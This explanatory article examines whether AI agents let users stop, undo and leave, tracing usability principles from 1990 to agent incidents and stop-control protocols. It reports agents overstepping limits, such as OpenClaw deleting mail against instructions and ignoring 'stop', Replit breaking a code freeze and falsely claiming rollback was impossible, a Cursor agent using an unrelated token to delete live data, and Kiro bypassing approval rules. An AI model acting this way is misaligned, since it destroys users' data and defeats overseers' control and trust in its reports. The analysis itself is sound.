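# Should AI agents preserve the user's ability to interrupt, undo and navigate away?

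## What do interrupting, undoing and leaving mean when software acts for the user?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. A chatbot produces text, and the reader decides what to do with it. An agent with access to a mailbox, files or a payment card can use or change them itself. People use agents to sort mail, write and run code, and buy goods, and an agent can work for hours on a single request.

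Definitions of an AI agent differ slightly. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, stress that an agent acts on someone's behalf "under limited direct supervision". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much work the system does between the points where a person takes part.

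Software designers have held since the 1980s that users should be able to stop a program, undo what it did and leave it. An exit is any way to do one of these things. Most of the software they had in mind did nothing until the user pressed a key. An agent keeps acting without waiting for input, which changes what stopping, undoing and leaving involve.

### An agent tidies an inbox

Suppose Marta, an accountant, comes back from holiday to 2,000 unread messages. Her firm has installed an email agent, and she asks it to archive the newsletters, delete the junk and answer anything simple. Marta is the user, and her firm is the operator, the business or administrator that deploys an agent and sets its limits. Before she made her request, the firm had decided whether the agent may delete mail and whether it must ask before sending any.

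Marta's request starts a run, a continuous stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes or someone stops it. The agent begins by searching her mailbox. Each request it makes to another program, here the mail server, is a tool call. Marta may see a line on her screen for each call, or only a spinning wheel. She can stop the run at this point with almost no consequence, because the agent has read her mail but not moved any of it.

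The agent then sorts what it found into 1,400 newsletters to archive, 300 pieces of junk to delete and a dozen messages to answer. These are pending actions, which the agent has planned but not carried out. The interface has to list them for Marta to notice that an invoice from a new supplier is among the junk and cancel its deletion.

Once the archiving starts, the agent's tool calls have side effects, which are changes outside the agent, in files, accounts or other people's affairs. If Marta stops the run halfway, 700 newsletters are in the archive and 700 are still in the inbox. She can easily move the first 700 back if she knows which ones they were, but her archive already held thousands of messages, so her ability to undo depends on whether the agent or the mail program kept a record.

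Deletion looks much the same on the screen whether or not it can be undone. Many mail services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks before erasing them. Marta can recover the supplier's invoice until then, but her screen may not show when that time runs out.

Then the agent answers a client and accepts a meeting on Thursday. Some mail programs wait a few seconds before sending, which leaves a brief chance to cancel. Once the message has gone, it sits in someone else's mailbox. Marta can write again to apologise and rearrange, but the client has read the first message and may have booked a train. (What can be reversed, what can only be made good and what can be neither is a large subject of its own.)

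Marta can close the browser tab at any moment, but whether that stops the agent depends on where it runs. If it runs on the provider's servers, it may keep archiving and sending replies while she is away.

Another firm could install the same agent, with the same underlying AI model, but require it to show every reply before sending. Marta's counterpart there could stop a bad reply before it went out, which Marta can't do. Wang and colleagues also concluded, from 695 documented incidents, that people's ability to notice a failing agent, halt it and reverse the damage depends heavily on the agent's setup, not only on its model.

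### Ways to stop and ways to leave

Interrupting an agent means intervening during a run, and people use the word "stop" for several kinds of intervention. Marta can pause the run while she looks, then let it continue from the same place. She can redirect it by typing "leave my clients' messages alone" and letting it carry on under the new instruction. She can also cancel it, which ends the run and drops any pending actions. None of the three puts back a message that the agent has already moved, though someone who presses a stop button in alarm may well expect it to.

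Feng and colleagues, who analysed the interfaces of 22 agent systems, distinguish interruption from takeover, in which the user assumes direct control of the agent's workspace or of steps in its workflow. Marta takes over when she halts the agent and sorts the rest of the mail herself. They also note that an action may be under way when the user intervenes with any of these controls. Designers must decide whether the system aborts it at once or lets the current step finish, and how to roll back safely after a takeover. If Marta presses the button in the middle of a call that moves 500 messages, aborting could leave only some of them moved, while letting the call finish would move them all.

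A user can leave a page, a conversation or a service. A person leaves a page by pressing the back button or closing the tab. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, advises designers in its *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* on going back that users should always be able to return to a previous point and should never lose work by pressing "back". Leaving a conversation means ending the exchange with the agent, so that it stops waiting for an answer and sends no more messages. To leave a service, Marta would withdraw the agent's permission to open her mailbox, take her data with her and close the account. Leaving in one of these ways does not mean leaving in the others. She can close the page while the run continues, or delete the conversation while the agent keeps its access to her mail.

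### Where the demand for exits came from

Rolf Molich and Jakob Nielsen, two usability specialists working in Denmark, listed nine principles for a good interface in *Improving a human-computer dialogue* (1990). One was "Provide Clearly Marked Exits". They wrote that a system "should never capture users in situations that have no visible escape", because people often choose a function by mistake and then need a way out that doesn't lead through a long series of further questions.

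The article reported on a contest in the Danish edition of *Computerworld*. Molich and Nielsen had printed a deliberately flawed design for a text-only telephone index and invited readers to find the faults. Seventy-seven people entered, many of them working designers and programmers. On average they found 11.2 of the 30 problems, and 3.5 of the 8 that Molich and Nielsen rated serious. One problem on the full list was that the opening prompt might have no emergency exit. The result is good evidence that professionals overlook such faults, but not that exits help users, because nobody tested the design on users and Molich and Nielsen said their checklist reflected personal experience.

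Nielsen revised the list in 1994 after a factor analysis of design projects, a statistical method for finding the few patterns behind many observations. The ten resulting principles are the same today, according to *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (Nielsen, 2023). The revised list put exits under "user control and freedom". The wording in the University of British Columbia's *List of Heuristics* keeps the emergency exit and adds "Support undo and redo", which the 1990 text lacks. The addition matters because a program can let users leave every screen and still make each deletion permanent.

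Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, first published his own list of interface design rules in 1985. In the 2016 version, *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues), the sixth rule is to permit easy reversal of actions. People who know they can undo an error are less anxious, and so more willing to try unfamiliar options. Reversal may apply to a single action, a data-entry task or a whole group of actions. The choice of unit matters a lot with agents, because Marta might want to restore one message, all the junk or the inbox as it was before lunch. The seventh rule is to keep users in control, because experienced users want the interface to respond to them and dislike surprises. Shneiderman and colleagues say that the rules come from experience and need to be validated in each domain.

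The point about learning was being taught to students by 1997. GroupLab's *Clearly Marked Exits*, a set of course notes from the University of Calgary, says that users quickly come to rely on undo and concludes that it should work throughout a system. That seems right, because people who have learned to experiment freely in most of a system will also experiment in the parts where undo doesn't work.

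### Shneiderman against Maes

At two conferences in early 1997, Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the case of a user who would rather not operate the software at all. Maes built what she called software agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their exchange.

Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, see the result immediately and can reverse it. He showed a program that displayed some 1,500 films as coloured dots. Moving a slider for length or year removed the films that didn't match within a tenth of a second. He argued that people feel in control when they can see what each of their movements does, and that this makes them take responsibility for the outcome. He feared that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents would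 encourage people to hold the computer responsible instead.

Maes replied that no set of sliders could cope with the web, which was vast, unstructured and always changing, or with untrained users who had too much to do. People with too much to do delegate, and she said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let a person tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD, asking $12, accepting no less than $9 and taking up to two months. The agent then bargained with other people's agents while its owner did something else. Apart from the rigid instructions, this is very close to what people now mean by an agent.

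Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that people be able to bypass them. She said users should be able to hand over tasks but "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that clever adaptive methods could operate out of sight, as they do in a car engine, provided that the part the user touches stays predictable. An off switch alone does not give users good control. Shneiderman warned that operators of cockpits and nuclear plants who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

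Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about responsibility. Maes thought that people should answer for their agents as they do for any other software, and saw no special problem. Shneiderman raised an awkward case from the second debate, where Maes had called Shneiderman's autofocus camera a sort of agent. A colleague photographed the event with that camera, and most of the pictures came out blurred because it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, the colleague for pressing the button, and perhaps the manufacturer. Marta, her firm and the company that built the email agent could share the blame for a bad reply in much the same way.

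An audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, and Maes answered that she had deliberately chosen tasks where an error would do little harm, since it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. A poor suggestion for a web page wastes a few seconds. That was a good reason to be relaxed about delegation in 1997, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can delete an invoice or accept a contract. Neither speaker offered an experiment comparing the two approaches on the same task, though Shneiderman pleaded for studies of real users doing real work.

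### Guidelines for AI products and rules for web pages

Two decades later a team led from Microsoft tried to put the accumulated advice in order. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, boiled 168 recommendations down to 18. They drew partly on Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles, which include a rule for weighing the expected costs and benefits of acting against those of waiting for the user. Three of the guidelines concern exits:

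- Guideline 8, efficient dismissal: make it easy to dismiss or ignore AI services that the user doesn't want.
- Guideline 9, efficient correction: make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong.
- Guideline 17, global controls: let the user set, across the whole system, what it monitors and how it behaves.

An early draft combined dismissal and correction in a single guideline, and the team split them so that a designer could check each separately. Correction and global control also needed separating, because several early evaluators mistook a change in the settings for a correction of one error. The distinction matters with an agent because Marta may want both to retrieve one invoice from the trash, which is a correction, and to forbid the agent to delete anything, which is a global control.

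Amershi and colleagues tested whether the guidelines applied to real products by having 49 design practitioners look for examples in 20 popular ones, including email filters, voice assistants and shopping recommendations. The practitioners reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Global controls, in particular, were relevant but not widely implemented. The study shows that practitioners could recognise the guidelines in use, but it did not measure whether users fared better where products followed them.

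The examples also show that the problem was mild then. The example of dismissal came from a practitioner who praised a shopping site for placing recommendations low on the page, where they were easy to scroll past. The example of correction was a voice assistant that displayed a new reminder with the words "Tap to Edit". In both cases the user was looking at the output and could ignore or fix it before it had much effect. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* acknowledges that further guidelines may be needed as AI becomes more capable.

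W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are stricter in form, with testable rules at three levels, from A, the most basic, to AAA. According to *Understanding SC 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap (Level A)*, anyone who can move into part of a page with the keyboard must be able to move out of it with the keyboard alone. If the way out is unusual, the page must tell them what it is. A dialogue box may keep the user inside temporarily, as long as Cancel or the Esc key closes it. The rule is needed because many people who rely on a keyboard have no other way to navigate.

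Under W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)*, users must be able to pause, stop or hide anything that starts to move, blink or scroll by itself beside other content and continues for more than five seconds, unless the movement is essential to the activity. W3C adopted the rule for people who are distracted by constant motion. For information that updates itself, W3C's *Understanding:Success Criterion 2.2.2* also allows a control that lets users set how often it updates.

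Rule 3.3.4 comes closest to the business of agents. As W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2010) words it, the rule covers web pages that create legal commitments or financial transactions, that change or delete data under the user's control, or that submit test answers. At least one of these must hold:

| Option | What the page must provide |
|---|---|
| Reversible | The user can reverse the submission |
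| Checked | The page checks the entries for errors and lets the user correct them |
| Confirmed | The user can review, confirm and correct the information before it becomes final |

This rule is at level AA. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* extends the same choice to every page that requires a user to submit information, because people with disabilities may be more likely to make mistakes or not to notice them. The wording dates from WCAG 2.0, and W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* records that the rules remain essentially the same in version 2.2, published in October 2023. Because the rules require only "at least one" of the options, a site that asks "Are you sure?" on a proper review page may then make the purchase final. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* on form errors, which is advisory, goes further and recommends that users be able to cancel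 financial transactions easily and that the site tell them how long they have to do so.

### What changes when the software acts

All of this advice assumes that the user is watching the screen. Shneiderman's film browser worked because the display changed as the user's hand moved. The user in Molich and Nielsen's article picks the wrong function, sees an unfamiliar screen and looks for the exit. But Marta is at lunch while her agent works, so even a clearly marked exit is of little use to her when something goes wrong. The agent may have made hundreds of tool calls by the time she returns, and she may not find the mistake among their results. According to Wang and colleagues, as agents become more autonomous, more time passes between the points where the user is involved, and during that time the agent acts directly on the user's files and accounts and on other people.

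When software acts for the user, its errors can also be actions rather than text on a screen. Wang and colleagues contrast two incidents. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot pestered a journalist with declarations of love, and the journalist could close the window. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database, and the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. Their collection comes from public incident reports, so it can't show how often such things happen, but it includes cases of harm to people who had never used the agent. Marta's client is in the same position and has no stop button.

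The older reasons for exits still apply when an agent acts for the user, though with different force. People still make mistakes, and now the agent makes some of its own on their behalf. Learning by trying also gets harder. A user can safely experiment with an unfamiliar menu because they can undo what they did, but a user who tries telling an agent to "answer anything simple" learns what it counts as simple from replies it has already sent.

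Even the WCAG rule on submissions protects users less when an agent fills in the form. Two of its three options, checking and confirming, rely on a person seeing the details before the submission becomes final. But the review page may appear only to the agent, which can click "confirm" and continue, so the site complies even though no person has reviewed the details. Only the third option, reversibility, still protects a user who wasn't there.

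Designers already apply the old principles to AI tools. Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, traces three current features to the clearly marked exits of 1990: the stop button, the forking of conversations (returning to an earlier point and continuing differently) and version control, which keeps earlier states of code. These features work well for programmers because most of what a coding agent changes is text that the programmer's own machine can store and restore. They would help Marta less, because her agent has written to a client.

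## What happens when users cannot stop or reverse an agent?

Marta is fictional, but Summer Yue had very similar trouble with a real inbox in February 2026. Yue is a director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

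The agent started deleting anyway. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who republished Yue's posts and described her screenshot, Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

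Yue had no working stop control on her phone. She could only send more messages, which did not interrupt the commands. OpenClaw (2026) soon released a test version that treats two of those messages, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", as orders to stop.

Yue's earlier instruction to wait for permission failed too. She said her large inbox filled the agent's working memory, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her admitting to a "rookie mistake" and overconfidence. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but didn't know whether she had missed one. The lost instruction explains why the agent stopped waiting for permission, but it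 explains less clearly why the agent went from suggesting deletions to making them.

Accounts differ on whether Yue lost the messages for good. Wang and colleagues write that the agent had "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, also describes the case as data loss, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The screenshot, which is better evidence than any of these accounts, shows the agent searching Gmail and planning to "trash" the old messages. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, during which the user can move them back, according to Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam*. Yue could therefore probably have restored most or all of them. Her posts about the incident don't mention whether she did,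 but they don't support the claim that the deletion was irreversible.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who believed for a time, wrongly, that he couldn't undo the deletion. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from instructions in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing on the live system could be changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent broke the freeze and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

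The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent, with nothing in the system to enforce it. Lemkin complained that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. Seconds after he posted this, the agent broke the freeze again, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He needed a way to block changes that didn't depend on the agent following instructions.

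When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack (2025) pointed out that a rollback's ability to reverse database changes was already documented in Replit's quick-start guide. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. It would be safer still if the interface showed which saved states exist, so that a panicking user doesn't have to rely on the agent's answer.

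The claim that the changes could not be reversed kept appearing after it was corrected. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* describes Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes", although it also quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, on the company's backups. Masad announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes a recovery method for each kind of database, with seven days of history for live data on one of its paid plans.

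### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test system. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a login problem and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete live data. The agent then deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume with a single call that took nine seconds.

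Nobody can read a log, understand it and press a button in that time. Railway's API, which programs use to control the service, also didn't require any confirmation. Crane had to use a three-month-old backup. The next morning, people came to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

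Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full", and reproduced a post of 27 April in which Crane confirmed the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", which was true only of the first weekend. The rental firms were still harmed, since a recovery on Monday is little help to someone who needed the booking on Saturday. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

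According to Abdelwahab, in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once, with no undo. Railway had designed the undo period for people using the dashboard. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster, though nothing in Crane's post suggests he knew about them.

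Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. On either account, a user in a hurry would likely end up with a token that had too much access.

### The drive that Antigravity wiped

When an agent deletes files on a person's own computer, no hosting company has spare copies. In late 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, who isn't a developer, was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to build a program that would sort photographs into folders by rating. He had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. While clearing temporary files for the project, the agent wiped his entire D: drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity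 vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025).

Tassos had given up the chance to refuse the command when he chose Turbo mode, and the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, so he couldn't undo it in the usual way either. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* adds that the agent used a "quiet" option, which suppresses warnings, and that the recovery program Recuva couldn't salvage his media files. He never got the deleted files back, but he already had copies of most of them on another drive.

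This is the only one of the four cases with clear evidence of permanent loss. Tassos accepted part of the blame and put the rest on the tool's makers, because the tool could issue such a command with no safeguard. That seems fair. A user who turns off approval prompts accepts that the agent will make some mistakes unchecked, but someone who knows only a little web code can't be expected to foresee that clearing a cache might erase a drive.

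The agent itself gave the explanation that the command had hit the whole drive instead of one folder. This is plausible, but agents' accounts of their own failures can be unreliable, and Lemkin's agent was confidently wrong about the rollback. The written "confession" that Crane published may be unreliable evidence of why his agent acted for the same reason.

### A study of 695 incidents

All four cases became public because the users posted about them. Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for patterns in a much larger set of published failures. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for 98 agent products by name, incidents that the collections had tagged as "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had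 950 candidates. They read the source reports for each and excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, it had caused no actual failure or harm, or the harm hadn't arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

They then sorted the remaining 695 incidents by what had gone wrong. Two of the researchers began with 200 incidents, wrote a short description of each breakdown and grouped similar ones. The team revised the groups over more than 16 rounds until 12 failure modes remained. To check the result, two researchers separately coded 139 incidents. They agreed well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

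Each incident was also labeled with a level of autonomy. In a low-autonomy case, the user takes part in every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In a high-autonomy case, the agent takes the lead, and the user only hands over the task, approves proposals or looks at the results. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. One incident can count under several modes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
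|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
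| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | A failure is visible, but too late for anyone to prevent its effect | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, without success | 25 | 17 | 42 |
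| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action, correct it or obtain redress | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once handled | 49 | 5 | 54 |

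High- and low-autonomy incidents differ most in whether people had time to intervene. In 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), a person could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect, compared with 6 of the 453 low-autonomy incidents (about 1%). PocketOS is one of the 54. In another, a request worded as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because an agent that works alone between check-ins will often finish before anyone can react. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts.

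Failures of repair are split almost evenly between the two levels of autonomy, so they are not unique to autonomous agents, but what people need to repair differs. A German journalist wanted Microsoft's Copilot to stop describing him as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days. In a high-autonomy case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then couldn't restore that person's place. Like Marta's client, the member had no way to stop the agent.

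In some of the 38 cases of limited visibility, a stop control might have worked if anyone had known to use it. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In another case, an attacker inserted instructions into the queue of an agent that traded cryptocurrency, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 had left the wallet.

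### Why the setup matters more than the model

Wang and colleagues consider an agent's setup more important than its model. The main parts of the setup are how much the agent completes between check-ins, whether it checks in before the step that matters, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Whoever deploys the agent decides all three. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same agent had been allowed only to report what it found, it would have returned a list.

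Better models will surely make fewer mistakes, but the setup will still determine how much damage each one does. A more careful agent might have checked what it was about to delete at PocketOS. But Crane was already paying for what he considered the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules in his project settings.

Wang and colleagues did not test this claim experimentally, but they propose an experiment that would keep the model and the task fixed and vary only the setup. The PocketOS case comes close to a natural version of that experiment, because the same deletion on the same platform could be undone for 48 hours if made through one route, but not at all if made through the other.

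They also noticed that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they used to give instructions. Users had few options between letting the system run and switching it off. Yue had to reach another machine. In Germany, an Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was away, and he couldn't silence it from his phone. The neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. Figma, a maker of design software, likewise disabled its whole AI design tool after finding that it kept reproducing Apple's weather app.

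A prohibition in the prompt doesn't fill that gap. Wang and colleagues call it "a request the agent weighs against others". Crane reached the same view after his own loss and argued that the limits have to be built into the access tokens and the services that carry out deletions. Even these limits can fail. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

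A long run without trouble is also poor evidence that an agent is safe. Yue's agent worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but she could infer little from that about how it would handle a much larger one.

### What press reports can't show

Estimating how common such failures are requires knowing how many runs agents complete, but incident collections contain only the runs that went wrong and attracted attention. The collections probably lean towards severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed.

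The search also missed cases. The team checked a random sample of 280 records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests more than 200 omissions in all. None of the 23 needed a new failure mode, so the list of modes seems more reliable than the counts. Comparing the two levels of autonomy is also difficult because the incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years. Differences between old and new products could therefore be mistaken for effects of autonomy.

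The record is weakest on reversibility. Neither collection has a field for whether anyone could undo the outcome, and first reports tend to describe the worst moment. Wang and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case where an agent's action also destroyed the backups needed to undo it, yet Railway recovered the data within days. They write that Tassos had nothing left to restore from, although most of his files survived on another drive. Some of their 42 cases of "no effective repair" may have ended better than first reported, and other users may have permanently lost work without telling a journalist. The companies that run agents are better placed to find out, because they can count how often users try to stop or reverse a run and how often it works.

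## Does the stop button stop the agent?

A stop button only sends a request, and several programs may have to act on it before the agent's side effects end. Suppose Marta presses "Stop" while her email agent is archiving newsletters. The interface passes the request to the control loop, the ordinary program that runs the AI model. The loop sends the model the conversation so far, carries out the tool call in the model's output, adds the result to the conversation and starts again. If the model is still generating its next tool call when Marta clicks, the loop can discard the unfinished text, and her mailbox doesn't change any further.

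Stopping is harder if the loop has just sent the mail server a command to move 500 messages. The loop can stop waiting for an answer, but the server will carry out the command unless a second message cancels it, and that message may arrive after the last newsletter has moved. The agent may also have started subagents, which work on parts of the task and have their own loops. Any of these agents may have given a remote service work to do later, such as a reply scheduled in a mail program. Marta's run has stopped only when the loop, the subagents and all the work they sent to other services have stopped.

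### Typing "stop" and enforcing it

Marta could also type "stop" into the chat, but this is much less reliable. The loop has to add her message to the conversation, and the model has to read it, treat it as overriding the task and reply without requesting another tool call. Her message has no effect until the loop next calls the model, so even a model that always obeys can't halt a tool call that is already running. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw had to go through the same steps.

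When the program that runs the model enforces the stop, the model plays no part in it. *Interrupt Agent* describes how this works in AgentScope, a software library for building agents. The developer's program cancels the running task, whether the model is producing text or a tool is working. AgentScope then leaves the conversation in a consistent state, so that the user can carry on with a new message. Otherwise, the conversation might contain a tool call with no result, and the model could wrongly assume that the call had succeeded.

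### Which key stops what

Coding agents have enforced stops, but a single key rarely stops everything. In Copilot's command-line version, according to GitHub, pressing Esc twice cancels the running shell command. If no command is running, it stops the current response, and if there is no response either, it stops background agents. A user with all three running may have to repeat the double press. Pressing Esc once at a permission prompt refuses only that request, and Copilot continues without the tool. GitHub recommends Esc for gradual intervention and describes Ctrl+C as a hard stop.

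In Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels the current input or the text that the model is generating. Anthropic lists a separate shortcut for killing all background subagents, which the user must press twice within three seconds. Background sessions also keep running after the user closes the terminal window, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*. In the command-line version of Devin, another coding agent, Esc interrupts the agent while it works. But in the panel that lists subagents, Esc only closes the panel, and the user has to press "x" to cancel the selected subagent, according to Cognition, Devin's maker.

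Keeping these controls separate lets a programmer stop one runaway command without losing an hour's work by three subagents. But someone who presses a key in alarm probably wants everything to stop, and may not know that anything else is running.

Outside programming, some agents have no documented stop control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Among the other ten, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents had no documented stop even though they run autonomously. Some business platforms only let an administrator stop all agents at once or withdraw the agent from use. If Marta's firm used such a platform, it could stop her agent only by stopping everyone else's too.

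Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, gave users particularly little control during a run. Staufer and colleagues found that users of two of the five browser agents in the index, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, couldn't easily step in or steer the agent once they had sent a request.

These findings come from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, only four of which sent substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the stop buttons, so some may not work well, and some agents may have one that isn't documented. The products may also have changed in the year since.

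### Protocols that let a server carry on

A stop that reaches the control loop still has to reach the tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that 20 of the 30 agents in the index support. MCP's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a server stop processing a request when it receives a cancellation. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

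The agent's side doesn't get a confirmation. It is also supposed to ignore any response to the cancelled request that arrives later, which keeps the software simple. Suppose the mail server sends Marta's reply to a client just before the cancellation arrives. Her agent is then supposed to ignore the response confirming that the email went out. Unless the interface checks some other way, she may believe that she stopped the email in time.

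How the agent cancels a request depends on the type of connection. Over the web, the agent cancels by closing the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A lost network connection can therefore cancel a request that nobody meant to stop.

Longer jobs have their own rules, which the Agentic AI Foundation says moved into a separate extension in the July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation request, but the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The job may still show as "working" afterwards and may even finish normally. The agent's side may delete all its records of the job as soon as it has sent the cancellation. An interface that shows "Cancelled" when it receives the acknowledgement could easily be wrong.

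The official MCP toolkit for the Ruby programming language follows the same approach. According to Model Context Protocol, a long-running tool has to check from time to time whether someone has cancelled it, because the toolkit doesn't forcibly end the tool's code. If the tool's author left out that check, the tool will run to the end.

Agent2Agent, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, also doesn't guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it. Version 1.0 has a cancel operation, but Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, says they can expect updates from a cancelled task to stop only "if supported". The documentation of one client library, pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, says cancellation may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support it.

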